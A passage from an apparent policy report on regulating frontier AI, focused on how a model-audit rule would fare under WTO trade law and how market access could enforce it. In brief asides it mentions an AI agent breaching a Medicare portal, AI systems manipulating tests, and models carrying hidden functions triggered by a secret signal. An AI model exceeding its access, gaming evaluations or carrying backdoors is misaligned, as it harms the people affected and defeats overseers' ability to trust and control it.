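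A shared slowdown by AI companies could conflict with competition law, which normally forbids rivals to agree to limit output because customers then pay more for less. Von Thun warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel" and prefers public rules such as the EU's. A government could also set the pace itself and publish its reasons, which would at least keep the companies from deciding in private how fast their competitors may move.

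Companies can still influence public rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers discuss, 13 described direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that companies would obtain weak rules, no rules, or rules that stress some goals at the expense of others. This complicates the charge that AI laboratories seek strict rules to hurt their rivals, because a company that wants to capture AI policy may find it easier to prevent a rule than to write a strict one.

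Interviews with 17 people cannot measure how often companies succeed, and they took place before the events of 2026. For the current proposals, the evidence supports outside testing and oversight of the laboratories, but it doesn't settle whether the laboratories would have asked for a slowdown without Chinese competition.

### What a commercial motive proves

A motive affects how far to trust a warning. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that a danger is real. A disinterested scientist would raise the alarm 90% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it is not. The belief after hearing the alarm is

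(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

A company that profits from alarm might also warn 90% of the time when the danger is real, but 60% of the time when it is not. Its warning raises the belief only to

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

The company's commercial motive removes nearly all the value of its warning as evidence, but it is not a reason to think the danger less likely than before the company spoke. It would be one only if the company were more likely to warn about false dangers than real ones. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss a risk because companies that would profit from regulation have joined sincere advocates in supporting it (the "bootleggers and Baptists" pattern). The same caution applies when companies deny a danger, as Anthropic did in June.

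Refuting a safety claim takes evidence about the risk or the measure. If people with the model do no better at a dangerous task than people with a search engine, in a trial large enough to detect a real difference, the claim that the model adds to the danger is doubtful. If attackers can switch to an equally capable model that the rule doesn't cover, the rule does little even though the danger is real. If a cheaper test catches the same models, the more expensive one isn't necessary.

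A refusal to accept equal treatment is a different kind of evidence. Suppose a laboratory supports the sample rule but asks to exempt its own models, which have the same abilities. The laboratory could still be right about the size of the biological danger, but it would have no safety argument for applying the rule only to its rivals. Regulators could reasonably keep the rule and reject the exemption.

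## Testing the rule against trade law

A government that adopts the sample rule may have to defend it at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members include the United States, China and the EU. Any member that believes a foreign rule breaks WTO law can take the dispute to a panel, usually of three trade specialists. Panels still rely on tests that the WTO's Appellate Body developed before it stopped working in 2019.

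Three WTO agreements matter most. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement) governs mandatory technical rules for goods and the procedures for proving compliance. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers trade in goods more broadly, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. A WTO panel would decide which agreement applies, whether the rule treats foreigners equally and follows an international standard, whether a milder rule would be enough, and whether the government applies the rule fairly. The government could also claim a security exception.

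Two versions of the sample rule lead to different results. The equal version, which is the narrow draft, requires every covered model, domestic or foreign, to have a certificate from an accredited auditor in any country that has joined the AI agreement. The named-country version requires that certificate only for models developed in a few listed countries.

### Good or service

Trade law has separate agreements for goods and services, and AI can fall under either. In *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, Sekine treats a self-driving car or a robot as a good, and AI that supplies information or ideas directly to users as a service. Products sold in both forms are harder to classify. A driver can buy car navigation as a device or download it as an app, for example, and it is still unclear which agreement applies. Model weights raise the same problem, since a developer could ship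 them on a disk or post them online. The EU sides with countries that would apply the services rules in such cases, although its AI Act mainly treats AI systems as products. A government challenging the Act could use either position against it.

The choice matters because GATS restricts governments less. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, explains that every member must treat services from all foreign countries alike, but must open its market and treat foreign suppliers no worse than local ones only in sectors it has listed. Many governments listed computer services in the 1990s, long before anyone sold access to a large AI model.

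An old listing can cover services a country did not mean to include. When Antigua challenged the US ban on online betting, the United States argued that it had never meant its listing of "recreational services" to include gambling. The Appellate Body held in 2005 that the listing did include gambling and that the ban amounted to a quota of zero. Sekine thinks the AI Act could break the same market-access rule if it keeps a listed service out of Europe.

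It is also unclear whether publishing a free open-weight model counts as trade, because no panel appears to have decided the question. A cautious drafter would write a rule that complies with both the goods and the services agreements.

### Equal treatment

Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement entitles imports to "treatment no less favourable" than that given to like domestic products and like products from any other country. Danger can make two products unlike. In 2001, the Appellate Body allowed France to treat asbestos differently from safer substitute fibres, because asbestos causes cancer. By the same reasoning, a model that gives serious help with a pandemic virus is not like one that gives none, even if people use both to write emails. Two models with the same dangerous ability are alike wherever their developers built them.

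A rule can be justified on safety grounds and still discriminate against imports. In 2009, the United States banned clove cigarettes and most other flavoured ones because they attract young smokers, but left menthol cigarettes on sale. Most of the clove cigarettes came from Indonesia, while nearly all the menthol ones were American. A panel rejected Indonesia's claim that the ban was unnecessary, but the Appellate Body ruled in 2012 that the menthol exemption broke Article 2.1. An AI safety rule would have the same flaw if it exempted domestic models with the same abilities as the foreign models it restricted.

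Wording a rule identically for foreign and domestic suppliers may not be enough either. Under Article XVII of GATS, identical treatment counts as less favourable if it "modifies the conditions of competition" in favour of domestic suppliers. Under a footnote to the article, governments need not compensate foreign suppliers for disadvantages that come simply from being foreign. The footnote probably covers the cost of translating documents for an audit, but probably not the cost of repeating an audit because officials reject a sound foreign certificate.

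The TBT Agreement also prohibits several of the protectionist uses of testing described earlier. Foreign applicants must not wait longer than domestic ones, fees must be equitable, and officials must protect confidential information about foreign products as carefully as they do for domestic ones. Members must accept foreign test results "whenever possible" if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. A government that doubts a foreign auditor's competence can still refuse the results, but its reason must relate to the quality of the test.

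### International standards

Members must base their technical rules on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for the aim. A rule that follows such a standard to protect health, safety or national security is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a challenger would have to rebut that presumption.

*Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) reports that the joint AI committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, had published 31 AI standards and was working on 36 more. Few of these would help with the sample rule. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, lets an outside auditor certify that a company manages its AI responsibly, but it doesn't test whether a model can help someone make a virus.

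Countries with frontier laboratories could write the missing test themselves, but their rules would not get the presumption if they kept other countries out. In 2012, the Appellate Body refused to treat a definition of dolphin-safe tuna as an international standard because the organisation behind it admitted new countries only by invitation. To support the presumption, a standard for dangerous AI abilities would need to come from a body open to all WTO members. Including every member could slow the work and make sensitive details about biological tests more likely to spread. One solution is to negotiate the pass mark openly and restrict access to the test questions.

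The presumption covers the technical requirement, such as "no serious help with a listed attack", but da Fonseca Azevedo notes that it does not extend to procedures for assessing compliance. A government could therefore follow an international standard exactly and still have to defend the cost and length of its audit.

### Necessity

Under Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement, a rule must not be "more trade-restrictive than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective". National security and the protection of human health or safety are among the listed objectives, so preventing a pandemic or a worldwide cyberattack easily qualifies. GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV likewise allow measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, break the test into four questions:

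1. How important is the aim?
2. How much does the rule contribute to it?
3. How severely does the rule restrict trade?
4. Could the government reasonably use a less restrictive alternative?

The last question often decides the case. South Korea once required shops to sell either imported or domestic beef, but not both, supposedly to stop them from passing off cheap imports as Korean. The Appellate Body found this unnecessary because Korea dealt with similar fraud in other products through ordinary inspections and penalties. A government that checks domestic AI models with a screening test would have similar trouble justifying a ban on foreign ones.

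Governments also have to defend a rule by its own purpose. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Guest Post on the US* (2015) explains this using a dispute over American labels showing where meat came from. Article 2.2 requires panels to consider "the risks non-fulfilment would create", and the Appellate Body counted only the risk of failing to achieve the labels' own objective, not other benefits they might have had. A government that adopts the sample rule to prevent mass-casualty attacks therefore can't later justify the rule's severity by pointing to privacy or jobs.

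Who bears the burden of proof depends on the agreement. Under Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement, the challenger must show that the rule is more restrictive than necessary, usually by proposing an alternative. Under GATT's general exceptions, the burden is in principle on the government that made the rule, according to *Justifiable Reasons*, a guide by Japan's trade ministry. The same applies under GATS, so classifying AI as a service can make a rule harder to defend once a challenger has shown a breach.

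Many defences fail the necessity test. Public Citizen, which campaigns against trade limits on regulation, puts the failure rate at 61%, compared with 37.5% for the looser test that applies to measures "relating to" aims such as conservation. But governments tend to challenge the rules that look easiest to defeat, so a well-drafted AI rule might do better than average.

### US–Shrimp: a sound aim badly applied

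Even a necessary rule can fail because of how officials apply it. The opening words of GATT Article XX rule out "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail" and any "disguised restriction on international trade". GATS Article XIV has almost the same wording.

The most useful precedent for AI is a dispute over shrimp imports and sea turtles. American law banned shrimp from countries whose fleets did not protect turtles from drowning in their nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the United States could act to protect turtles, which migrate across oceans, but ruled against the way it had applied the law. American officials required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme, and they refused even shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if it came from an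 uncertified country. They gave Caribbean states three years to adjust, but the Asian complainants only four months. Countries denied certification got no formal hearing, written reasons or appeal.

The United States kept the law but changed the guidelines for applying it. It began to accept foreign programmes that were comparably effective, gave countries a chance to respond before it refused them, and opened talks on protecting turtles in the Indian Ocean. Malaysia challenged the revised rules and lost in 2001. The Appellate Body held that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not need to reach an agreement before restricting imports.

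Consistent with this history, METI says that a government has to revise a measure that fails the necessity test, but that if the measure fails only under the opening words, the government can keep it and reconsider how to apply it.

The parallel with AI is close, because a dangerous model can also harm people far from where it was made. But the turtle rule was a conservation measure, so it only had to relate to conservation. The case therefore doesn't show whether the sample rule would pass a necessity test.

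### The security exception

GATT Article XXI lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", and GATS Article XIV *bis* uses the same words. Under both articles, the action must also concern nuclear materials or military supplies, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A separate clause covers duties under the UN Charter, so a binding Security Council resolution on AI could justify restrictions, though any permanent member could veto such a resolution.

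The United States has long argued that the phrase "it considers" leaves the whole decision to the government concerned. In 2019, a panel rejected that reading in *Russia–Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its road and rail freight to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel decided it could check for itself whether an emergency existed. In the passages Sekine quotes, the panel counted armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis" and general instability as emergencies, but not mere political or economic differences. Relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 plainly qualified as an emergency. Russia then only had to identify its security interests in good faith and show that the restrictions were a plausible way to protect them, and the panel ruled in its favor.

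The exception is a poor fit for AI safety rules. Sekine doubts that the AI Act could rely on the emergency clause in peacetime. An unknown person who might use a model to start a pandemic is a grave danger, but not a crisis between states. The version that names countries has a better claim to the exception if relations with each listed country are hostile enough.

Since the 2019 ruling, other panels have reviewed security claims. In December 2022, panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no emergency. China filed a WTO complaint against American limits on chip exports the same month. The United States replied that the WTO is not the place to settle national security questions.

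### The two versions compared

| Step | Equal version | Named-country version |
|---|---|---|
| Good or service | Unsettled, so prepare for both | The same |
| Equal treatment | Probably passes | Fails if like models from elsewhere escape the audit |
| International standard | Helps, if an open body adopts the test | Little help, since the standard would not single out countries |
| Necessity | Likely to pass if the audit works | Weak, because attackers can use other models |
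| Fair application | Depends on reasons, appeals and access for auditors | Likely to fail unless the danger is specific to those countries |
| Security exception | Probably unavailable in peacetime | The main defence, if there is an emergency |

An attacker can switch to an equally dangerous model from an unlisted country, so a challenger can argue that the named-country rule contributes little to safety and is therefore not necessary. This argument is better than proposing audits for all models as a milder alternative, because auditing all models would restrict more trade than auditing a few.

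The named-country version would be stronger if origin created a danger that the audit could not detect. If there were good evidence that a government forced its developers to build in hidden functions triggered by a secret signal, an importing country could reasonably treat that government's models differently, as other countries once did with British cattle. A general reputation for hostility would not be enough to justify different treatment.

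The equal version could also be challenged because it accepts certificates only from auditors in countries that have joined the AI agreement. A developer elsewhere has to hire a foreign auditor even if its own country has a competent one, and a WTO member outside the agreement could call that unjustified discrimination. Letting qualified auditors from any country apply for accreditation would remove most of the problem.

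### Forecasts for AI laws

No panel has yet judged an AI law of this kind, so drafters must rely on scholars' forecasts. In *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, Soprana (2024) examines the AI Act's prohibitions, including its ban on AI that infers workers' emotions except for medical or safety uses. She finds that these prohibitions could conflict with both agreements. Her finding does not cover the Act's duties for large general-purpose models.

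Sekine is more optimistic about the Act as a whole. He thinks the EU could justify it under the general exceptions, though necessity would be the hardest requirement to meet because the Act can keep a product off the market altogether. The two views are compatible, since a government needs an exception only when its rule conflicts with an obligation.

Trager and colleagues consider trade controls under which countries would refuse AI products from places that an international body had not certified as meeting agreed international standards. They argue that such controls, if effective, would probably pass the necessity test, because protecting lives would weigh heavily in favour of restriction and an agreed standard would reflect a shared understanding of the aim and the costs.

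The argument is plausible, but it depends on the controls working, and nobody can yet show that an AI control works. Fair application is also a problem, because a safe model from an uncertified country would be excluded, just as turtle-safe shrimp were in 1998. Participating governments could reduce that risk by admitting any model that passed the audit.

### Graver risks and harsher rules

The necessity test restrains governments less as the claimed risk gets worse. A less trade-restrictive alternative defeats a rule only if it achieves the government's chosen level of protection, which may be very high. In the asbestos case, Canada argued that workers could handle the material safely under controls. The Appellate Body accepted France's aim of halting the spread of asbestos-related disease and concluded that controls would not achieve it. Asbestos had already killed many people, but a government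 could claim the same freedom for an AI rule based on a forecast.

Suppose, for illustration, that a country faces a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe costing the world 10 trillion dollars. The sample rule's audit would cut the chance to 0.02%, and a ban on all foreign models would cut it to 0.015%. If the government's declared aim is a chance of no more than 0.02%, the audit is a good enough alternative and the ban fails. If the aim is the lowest possible chance, the audit falls short and the ban may pass. Yet the ban's additional benefit is only

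0.00005 × 10 trillion dollars = 500 million dollars a year.

A ban that cost 5 billion dollars a year more than the audit would cost far more than its benefits justified, but trade law might not reject it for that reason. Although the Appellate Body described its approach as "weighing and balancing", measures have usually failed because they contributed little to their aim or because an equally protective alternative existed, not because their costs exceeded their benefits.

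Limiting the sample rule to a narrow subject doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse, because a government could cite harms as large as those the rule covers to justify almost any restriction, including a complete ban.

A drafter therefore has to limit a rule's severity separately from its scope. The rule could state the level of protection it aims for, so that a challenger can test whether an alternative would achieve it. Equal treatment also limits severity, because a government that must impose the same ban on its own developers will think harder before choosing it. This limit is weaker in a country with no AI developers, though local companies and the public would still lose access to the banned models.

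### Evidence for an event that has never happened

The hormone-treated beef case shows what evidence a WTO panel may expect. It arose under a separate agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which requires governments to assess a risk before restricting trade. That agreement wouldn't apply to the sample rule, but a panel might still look to the case for guidance because the TBT Agreement lists "available scientific and technical information" as relevant.

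The European studies found a general link between hormones and cancer, but they did not examine residues in meat from cattle treated to grow faster. The Appellate Body held in 1998 that the studies were not specific enough. One scientist estimated that meat from treated cattle might give one woman in a million breast cancer, but he had no study of the residues to support the figure, and the judges gave it little weight.

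The judges were more flexible in other ways. They did not require a government to express a risk as a number, and they allowed it to follow a respected minority of scientists. A government could also consider how people actually misuse a product, which matters for AI because the listed attacks are all misuse. The judges also recognised that governments often act more cautiously when the damage would be irreversible.

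By that standard, a government couldn't defend the sample rule by citing Covid-19 and the rapid progress of AI. It would need evidence about the models the rule covers. But nobody can calculate the frequency of an event that has never happened, and a panel that demanded such a figure would forbid every precaution against a first catastrophe. If a panel accepted mere possibility instead, governments could justify any restriction.

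A better standard would be to ask for evidence on each link in the chain:

| Link | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| The model gives serious help | Controlled trials against other sources of information |
| That help could lead to mass harm | Past pandemics and cyberattacks, and assessments by independent experts |
| The rule would hinder an attacker | Tests of comparable models that the rule does not cover |

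In a dispute over the first link, both sides could cite the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no significant benefit from AI but was too small to rule one out. The panel would then need larger trials, or a rule for deciding without them.

The food-safety agreement lets governments restrict trade provisionally when the evidence is insufficient, as long as they seek more evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. In 1999, Japan lost a case over its testing of imported fruit, partly because it had done neither. The TBT Agreement has no equivalent clause, but the sample rule could include one and require the government to pay for the missing trials. For loss of control, even the first link would be difficult to test, so a trade restriction on that ground would be much harder to defend.

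### Enforcement without an appeals court

The United States began blocking appointments to the Appellate Body in 2017, complaining that its members exceeded their powers. Since December 2019, the body has lacked the three members it needs to hear a case. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, but the dispute then stops because nobody can decide the appeal. The United States filed such appeals in January 2023 after losing the steel and aluminium cases.

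Some disputes can still reach a final ruling. The EU, China, Japan, Britain and other WTO members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, and in July 2025 arbitrators decided an appeal between the EU and China over patent lawsuits. A Chinese complaint about a European AI rule could therefore end in a binding decision. The United States has not joined the agreement, so a complaint about an American rule probably couldn't, unless the United States accepted the panel's findings.

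Rulings had limited force even when the court worked. The EU kept its hormone ban after losing, and for years the United States imposed extra tariffs on about $117 million of European exports. After the gambling case, Antigua won permission to suspend obligations worth up to $21 million a year, which put very little pressure on the United States to comply. The United States moved instead to withdraw gambling from its list of services. GATS allows this if the government negotiates compensation with affected members, so a country that wanted to regulate AI as it chose could try to remove the relevant computer services in the same way.

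Without a reliable court, trade law is most useful before a rule takes effect. Members must give notice of a draft technical rule that could significantly affect trade and does not follow an international standard, and consider other members' comments. In an emergency, they can adopt the rule first and take comments afterwards. According to da Fonseca Azevedo, governments have already notified AI measures to the WTO's TBT Committee and raised concerns about one another's rules there. The committee can't strike down a rule, but a ministry can change a draft much more easily than a law.

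Sekine recommends agreements between smaller groups of countries to develop more detailed AI rules. Da Fonseca Azevedo cites a count of five such agreements with provisions specifically on AI, and most of these provisions only encourage cooperation. Large economies can also retaliate on their own. Since 2021, for example, EU law has allowed trade sanctions against a country that blocks a WTO case by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear it. A small country can't make a comparable threat, so its best chance of changing a protectionist AI rule is to object while the rule is still a draft, preferably together with larger trading partners.

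## Enforcing the rule through access to markets

An agreement on the sample rule would not bind countries that refuse to sign it. One capable country outside the agreement could weaken the rule and still benefit from other countries' precautions. Members therefore need a way to make staying out worse for a country than joining.

Members of an agreement on AI safety rules have few ways to get an outside country to comply. Aid can win over a poor country but not a rich one. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them. Trade restrictions are the usual choice because each member can impose them under its own law, without the outsider's consent, and lift them when the outsider changes course. They also stop foreign developers that skip the required audit from undercutting domestic ones that pay for it, so they appeal to protectionists as well.

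An outsider gains from joining if

members' share of its AI exports × its profit from AI exports > cost of the rule.

Suppose the rule would cost a country $3 billion a year, and the country earns $10 billion in annual profit from AI exports. It should join once members buy more than 30% of those exports. The first few members put little pressure on anyone, but each new member increases the export profit a country loses by staying out.

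Trager and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most treaties failed to produce their intended effects and that those tied to trade or finance did best. Many of the successful treaties were about trade itself, so the finding only modestly supports using trade to enforce a safety rule.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed a permanent institution, the International AI Organization, to support enforcement through market access. Their proposal covers civilian AI and leaves military systems to other negotiations. The organization would draw up common minimum standards with national regulators and companies. It would then certify countries, checking whether each has put the standards into law and can enforce them. Each country's own regulator would inspect the companies.

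This division of labour protects trade secrets. International inspectors who test models inside a frontier laboratory might also learn how to build them, and some researchers believe that countries once used the IAEA to pick up nuclear secrets in this way. The division also makes governments responsible for enforcement, and they can fine a laboratory or close a data centre. Under the design, each country would license its large AI developers, models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer, so a regulator could discover a hidden project through its supplier. Countries without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor their companies.

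The weak point is that a government may go easy on its own leading company. A powerful state could demand to inspect foreign developers itself before trading with them. Trager and colleagues expect such demands to be controversial and warn that they could make the international certificate less valuable.

Members would put pressure on outsiders by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. Developers in those countries would lose foreign customers, as would local manufacturers that use their models, so both would have a reason to lobby their government to join.

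Members could also withhold specialised chips, advanced models and other inputs. A shortage of chips directly slows an outsider's progress towards a dangerous model, whereas an import ban only reduces its income. Withholding works only if suppliers act together. The design would therefore copy the "no undercut" policy of existing export-control groups for weapons technology, which is meant to stop a buyer refused by one member from buying from another.

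The last step makes enforcement a condition of certification. Normally each member wants the others to bear the cost of cutting off a violator. But a member that keeps buying from an uncertified country loses its own certificate, so enforcement happens by default and members would have to act together to avoid it. The condition could also bring the regime down. If the United States left, Canada would have to block American AI or lose its certificate, and Canada sells most of its exports to the United States. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a key market could set off a cascade.

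They present the system as suitable for harms ranging from algorithmic bias to threats to public safety. The trade penalty would be the same for all of these harms, so a country could lose access to foreign markets over a disagreement about fairness. Founders who want a narrow regime would need to list the permitted subjects in its charter.

### The proposals of 2026

Trager (2026) returned to the idea in a December article in Foreign Affairs. Governments could now found the body through a summit declaration, as the G7 did with the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. He thinks this would take months. The body's standards could forbid models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require strict oversight when AI systems develop their successors. These standards address global catastrophic risk more directly than the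 2023 version did.

He also says the Netherlands could refuse to supply its chipmaking machines, Germany its optical equipment, South Korea its memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan their chipmaking materials. To check compliance, the body would read each country's published laws and collect data from the companies that sell computing power to frontier developers. Reading laws takes little effort, but it only shows what companies are supposed to do, and it would not have revealed the OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare portal.

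Another proposal relies on customers instead of suppliers. In an October commentary for Project Syndicate, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr urged middle powers (sizeable countries other than the two AI leaders) to make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-deployment tests and independent audits. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), PYMNTS's summary of the commentary, lists India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members as candidates. It also says that LaForge and Orr want an agenda ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

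Those countries together produce somewhat more than a quarter of world output, about as much as the United States. An American developer would almost certainly pay for a 20-million-dollar audit to avoid losing access to all their markets. It would be much less likely to give up a training run that it expected would put it ahead of every competitor. Those countries could therefore use market access to enforce testing rules more easily than limits on training.

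Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks pursuing such leverage is unrealistic. He wants safety advocates in these countries to work on making the use of AI go well at home. He is most doubtful about stopping development in California or Beijing, and less doubtful about audits, because a developer can comply with them without changing its plans much.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that the two countries could agree on catastrophic risk even though they will not soon agree on privacy, censorship or military use. Under her proposal, they would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or increasingly skilful attempts to manipulate tests. If these signs showed a dangerous ability approaching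 faster than safeguards, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development.

Wagman does not expect perfect verification. She wants cheating to be detectable and costly enough that compliance becomes the rational choice, which means

probability of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating.

In the earlier example of a race, a state gained half a billion dollars by abandoning the precaution while its rival kept to it. If the chance of detection is 25%, a penalty above 2 billion dollars is enough to deter the state. But if a government expects a secret lead in AI to be worth 200 billion dollars, the penalty has to exceed 800 billion, which is more than the entire goods trade between the United States and China in 2024 (about 580 billion). The threat of losing trade can deter ordinary cheating, but perhaps not a government that thinks it is about to win.

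### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that a trade restriction can work well under good conditions. Its members agreed to stop importing CFCs and similar ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members from 1990, and to stop exporting to them from 1993. They later banned imports of listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could keep trading if a meeting of the members found that it respected the limits anyway. By 2009 every country in the United Nations had joined, and members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals.

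The threat was credible because the protocol could take effect only after ratification by countries that accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption, so a manufacturer outside the agreement risked losing most of its customers. South Korea, which exported electrical goods, joined in 1992, and accounts of the protocol often cite the trade ban as one reason. Nobody can neatly separate the ban's effect from the effects of the fund for poorer members and the arrival of substitutes.

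DuPont, an American company and the largest producer of CFCs, had been a powerful opponent of regulation for years. Around 1980 it cut back its research on substitutes, which cost more and would attract few customers while CFCs remained legal. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs altogether. Regulation would create a market for the substitutes, and CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue.

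AI has a partial equivalent. A developer whose model already passes the audit would benefit if rivals had to pass it too, and most customers have no use for help with making a virus. But governments wanted CFCs only for uses such as refrigeration and air conditioning, which substitutes could also serve. Some governments want a model specifically for its ability to break into computers, so a safer model without that ability would not satisfy them.

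### Aviation audits

Aviation is the closest model for certifying countries. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but national authorities can impose penalties, as Trager and colleagues explain. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can restrict all of a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards.

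In May 2021, the United States downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating. Mexican airlines could continue their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023. The pressure worked, but it took more than two years and affected well-run airlines as well as badly run ones. American airlines could still add flights to Mexico during that time, so a measure with a sound safety purpose also gave them an advantage.

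European rules can distinguish between airlines from the same country. The EU banned every Indonesian airline in 2007 but let Garuda, the national carrier, and three others return in 2009 after they showed they were safe. The rest had to wait until 2018. An AI regime could likewise admit a developer that passes the audit even if its country has failed certification. This would answer the main complaint in the shrimp case, where the United States excluded shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods because of the country it came from.

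Flying has become far safer. Trager and colleagues count 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers had grown many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and training would have produced much of that improvement whatever the regulations. The figures show that strict safety rules can coexist with rapid growth, but they do not measure the effect of the audits.

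ICAO also helps countries that fail its audits. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials, and the country resolved the most serious concern. Such training suits a country that lacks inspectors but would do nothing about one that is lax on purpose.

### The carbon border charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism applies pressure through a price instead of a ban. European factories have to pay for their carbon emissions, so the EU charges importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity for the emissions from producing them. Otherwise production could move to countries with no carbon price, just as AI development could move to countries with weaker rules. If the exporting country already charges for carbon, the importer can deduct what the producer paid.

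The charge took effect in January 2026, after two years in which importers only had to report emissions. Importers will buy the first certificates in February 2027 to cover their 2026 imports. The cost will then rise until 2034 as the EU phases out the free emission permits it gives its own factories.

India, China and other exporters call the EU's carbon charge protectionist. In May 2025 Russia opened a WTO dispute over it by requesting consultations, the stage before a complainant can ask for a panel, and in July the BRICS group of emerging economies condemned such measures. No panel has ruled on the charge. The critics' best evidence is the free permits, because European factories that receive them do not yet pay the full carbon price. In the EU's favour, the importer's bill depends on emissions, not nationality, and a clean foreign factory can lower that bill by submitting verified figures.

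The charge seems to have influenced policy abroad even before anyone paid it. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to Europe, passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for its own carbon market. By charging its own factories, Turkey can keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. Other countries with new carbon markets had planned them for years, so the EU's charge is not the only reason for them.

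The sample rule could easily include a similar deduction. A foreign developer that had already paid for an equivalent audit would owe nothing more, and one that had not would pay for an audit in the importing country. But a carbon charge can be set in proportion to the damage because each tonne does about the same harm, whereas no fee would make it acceptable to sell a model that helps people start pandemics. The rule can therefore charge developers for testing, but it still has to exclude models that fail.

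In December 2025 the Commission also proposed extending the charge to about 180 products made largely of steel and aluminium, because manufacturers could avoid the charge on the metal by importing finished goods. This reasoning is sound, and it could also justify extending an AI import rule from models to nearly everything that people make with them.

### An import ban when AI is in everything

A ban on goods that "embody" uncertified AI would be hard to manage because so many products could contain it. A Korean carmaker might use one model to design a door, another to write the software and a third to translate the manual. If a car has 50 suppliers, and each has a 10% chance of using a model from an uncertified country, the chance that none of them does is 0.9⁵⁰, or about one in 200.

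Companies already mix models from rival countries. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Airbnb uses the Chinese model Qwen in a customer-service application, and that the delivery company DoorDash, the legal-services firm Harvey and the coding application Cursor also use Chinese models. Programmers around the world use Cursor, so if China were uncertified, a literal reading of the ban could cover any product that ran on software written with Cursor.

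Timber certification offers one way to trace such inputs. Trager and colleagues describe how auditors follow certified wood through every owner from forest to shop, because it looks the same as any other wood. A similar system for AI would need records of which models every supplier had used, even for tasks as small as drafting an email. Large companies could keep such records, but a small exporter in Vietnam might lose its customers for lack of paperwork, even though its products were harmless.

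The Montreal Protocol's members faced almost the same choice. The treaty required them to consider banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. In 1993 the members decided that this was not feasible, so the ban covered only products that contained CFCs. The treaty succeeded without the wider ban.

For AI, import restrictions would naturally stop at the model itself and any product that gives users access to it. A car designed with a dangerous model cannot help anyone make a virus, so refusing the car would not directly improve safety and would only put pressure on the country that made it. That purpose can be legitimate, but a government would find it harder to pass the necessity test when the goods it blocks have so little to do with the harm it cites.

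A very broad threat may also be hard to believe. China exported goods worth more than 3.5 trillion dollars in 2024. A member that blocked most of its imports from China over a Chinese chatbot would cause shortages in its own shops, and the Chinese government would know this. Any domestic industry that wanted relief from a foreign competitor could also ask officials to investigate that competitor's use of AI.

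### Models that do not pass through customs

Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than goods and that export rules would have to evolve. When smugglers brought illegal CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, customs officers in Miami could at least look for the cylinders, but a person can download a model's weights in minutes or use an online service hosted abroad without importing anything physical.

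Access to online services is hard to block, as China shows. It has approved no American models, and American companies officially refuse Chinese users. MacCarthy nevertheless reports that American models are popular with Chinese researchers and company experts, who reach them through intermediaries in other countries. The Chinese authorities tolerated this until they recently began telling users to remove Anthropic's models. An ordinary democracy should not expect to prevent such access when China's extensive internet controls have not.

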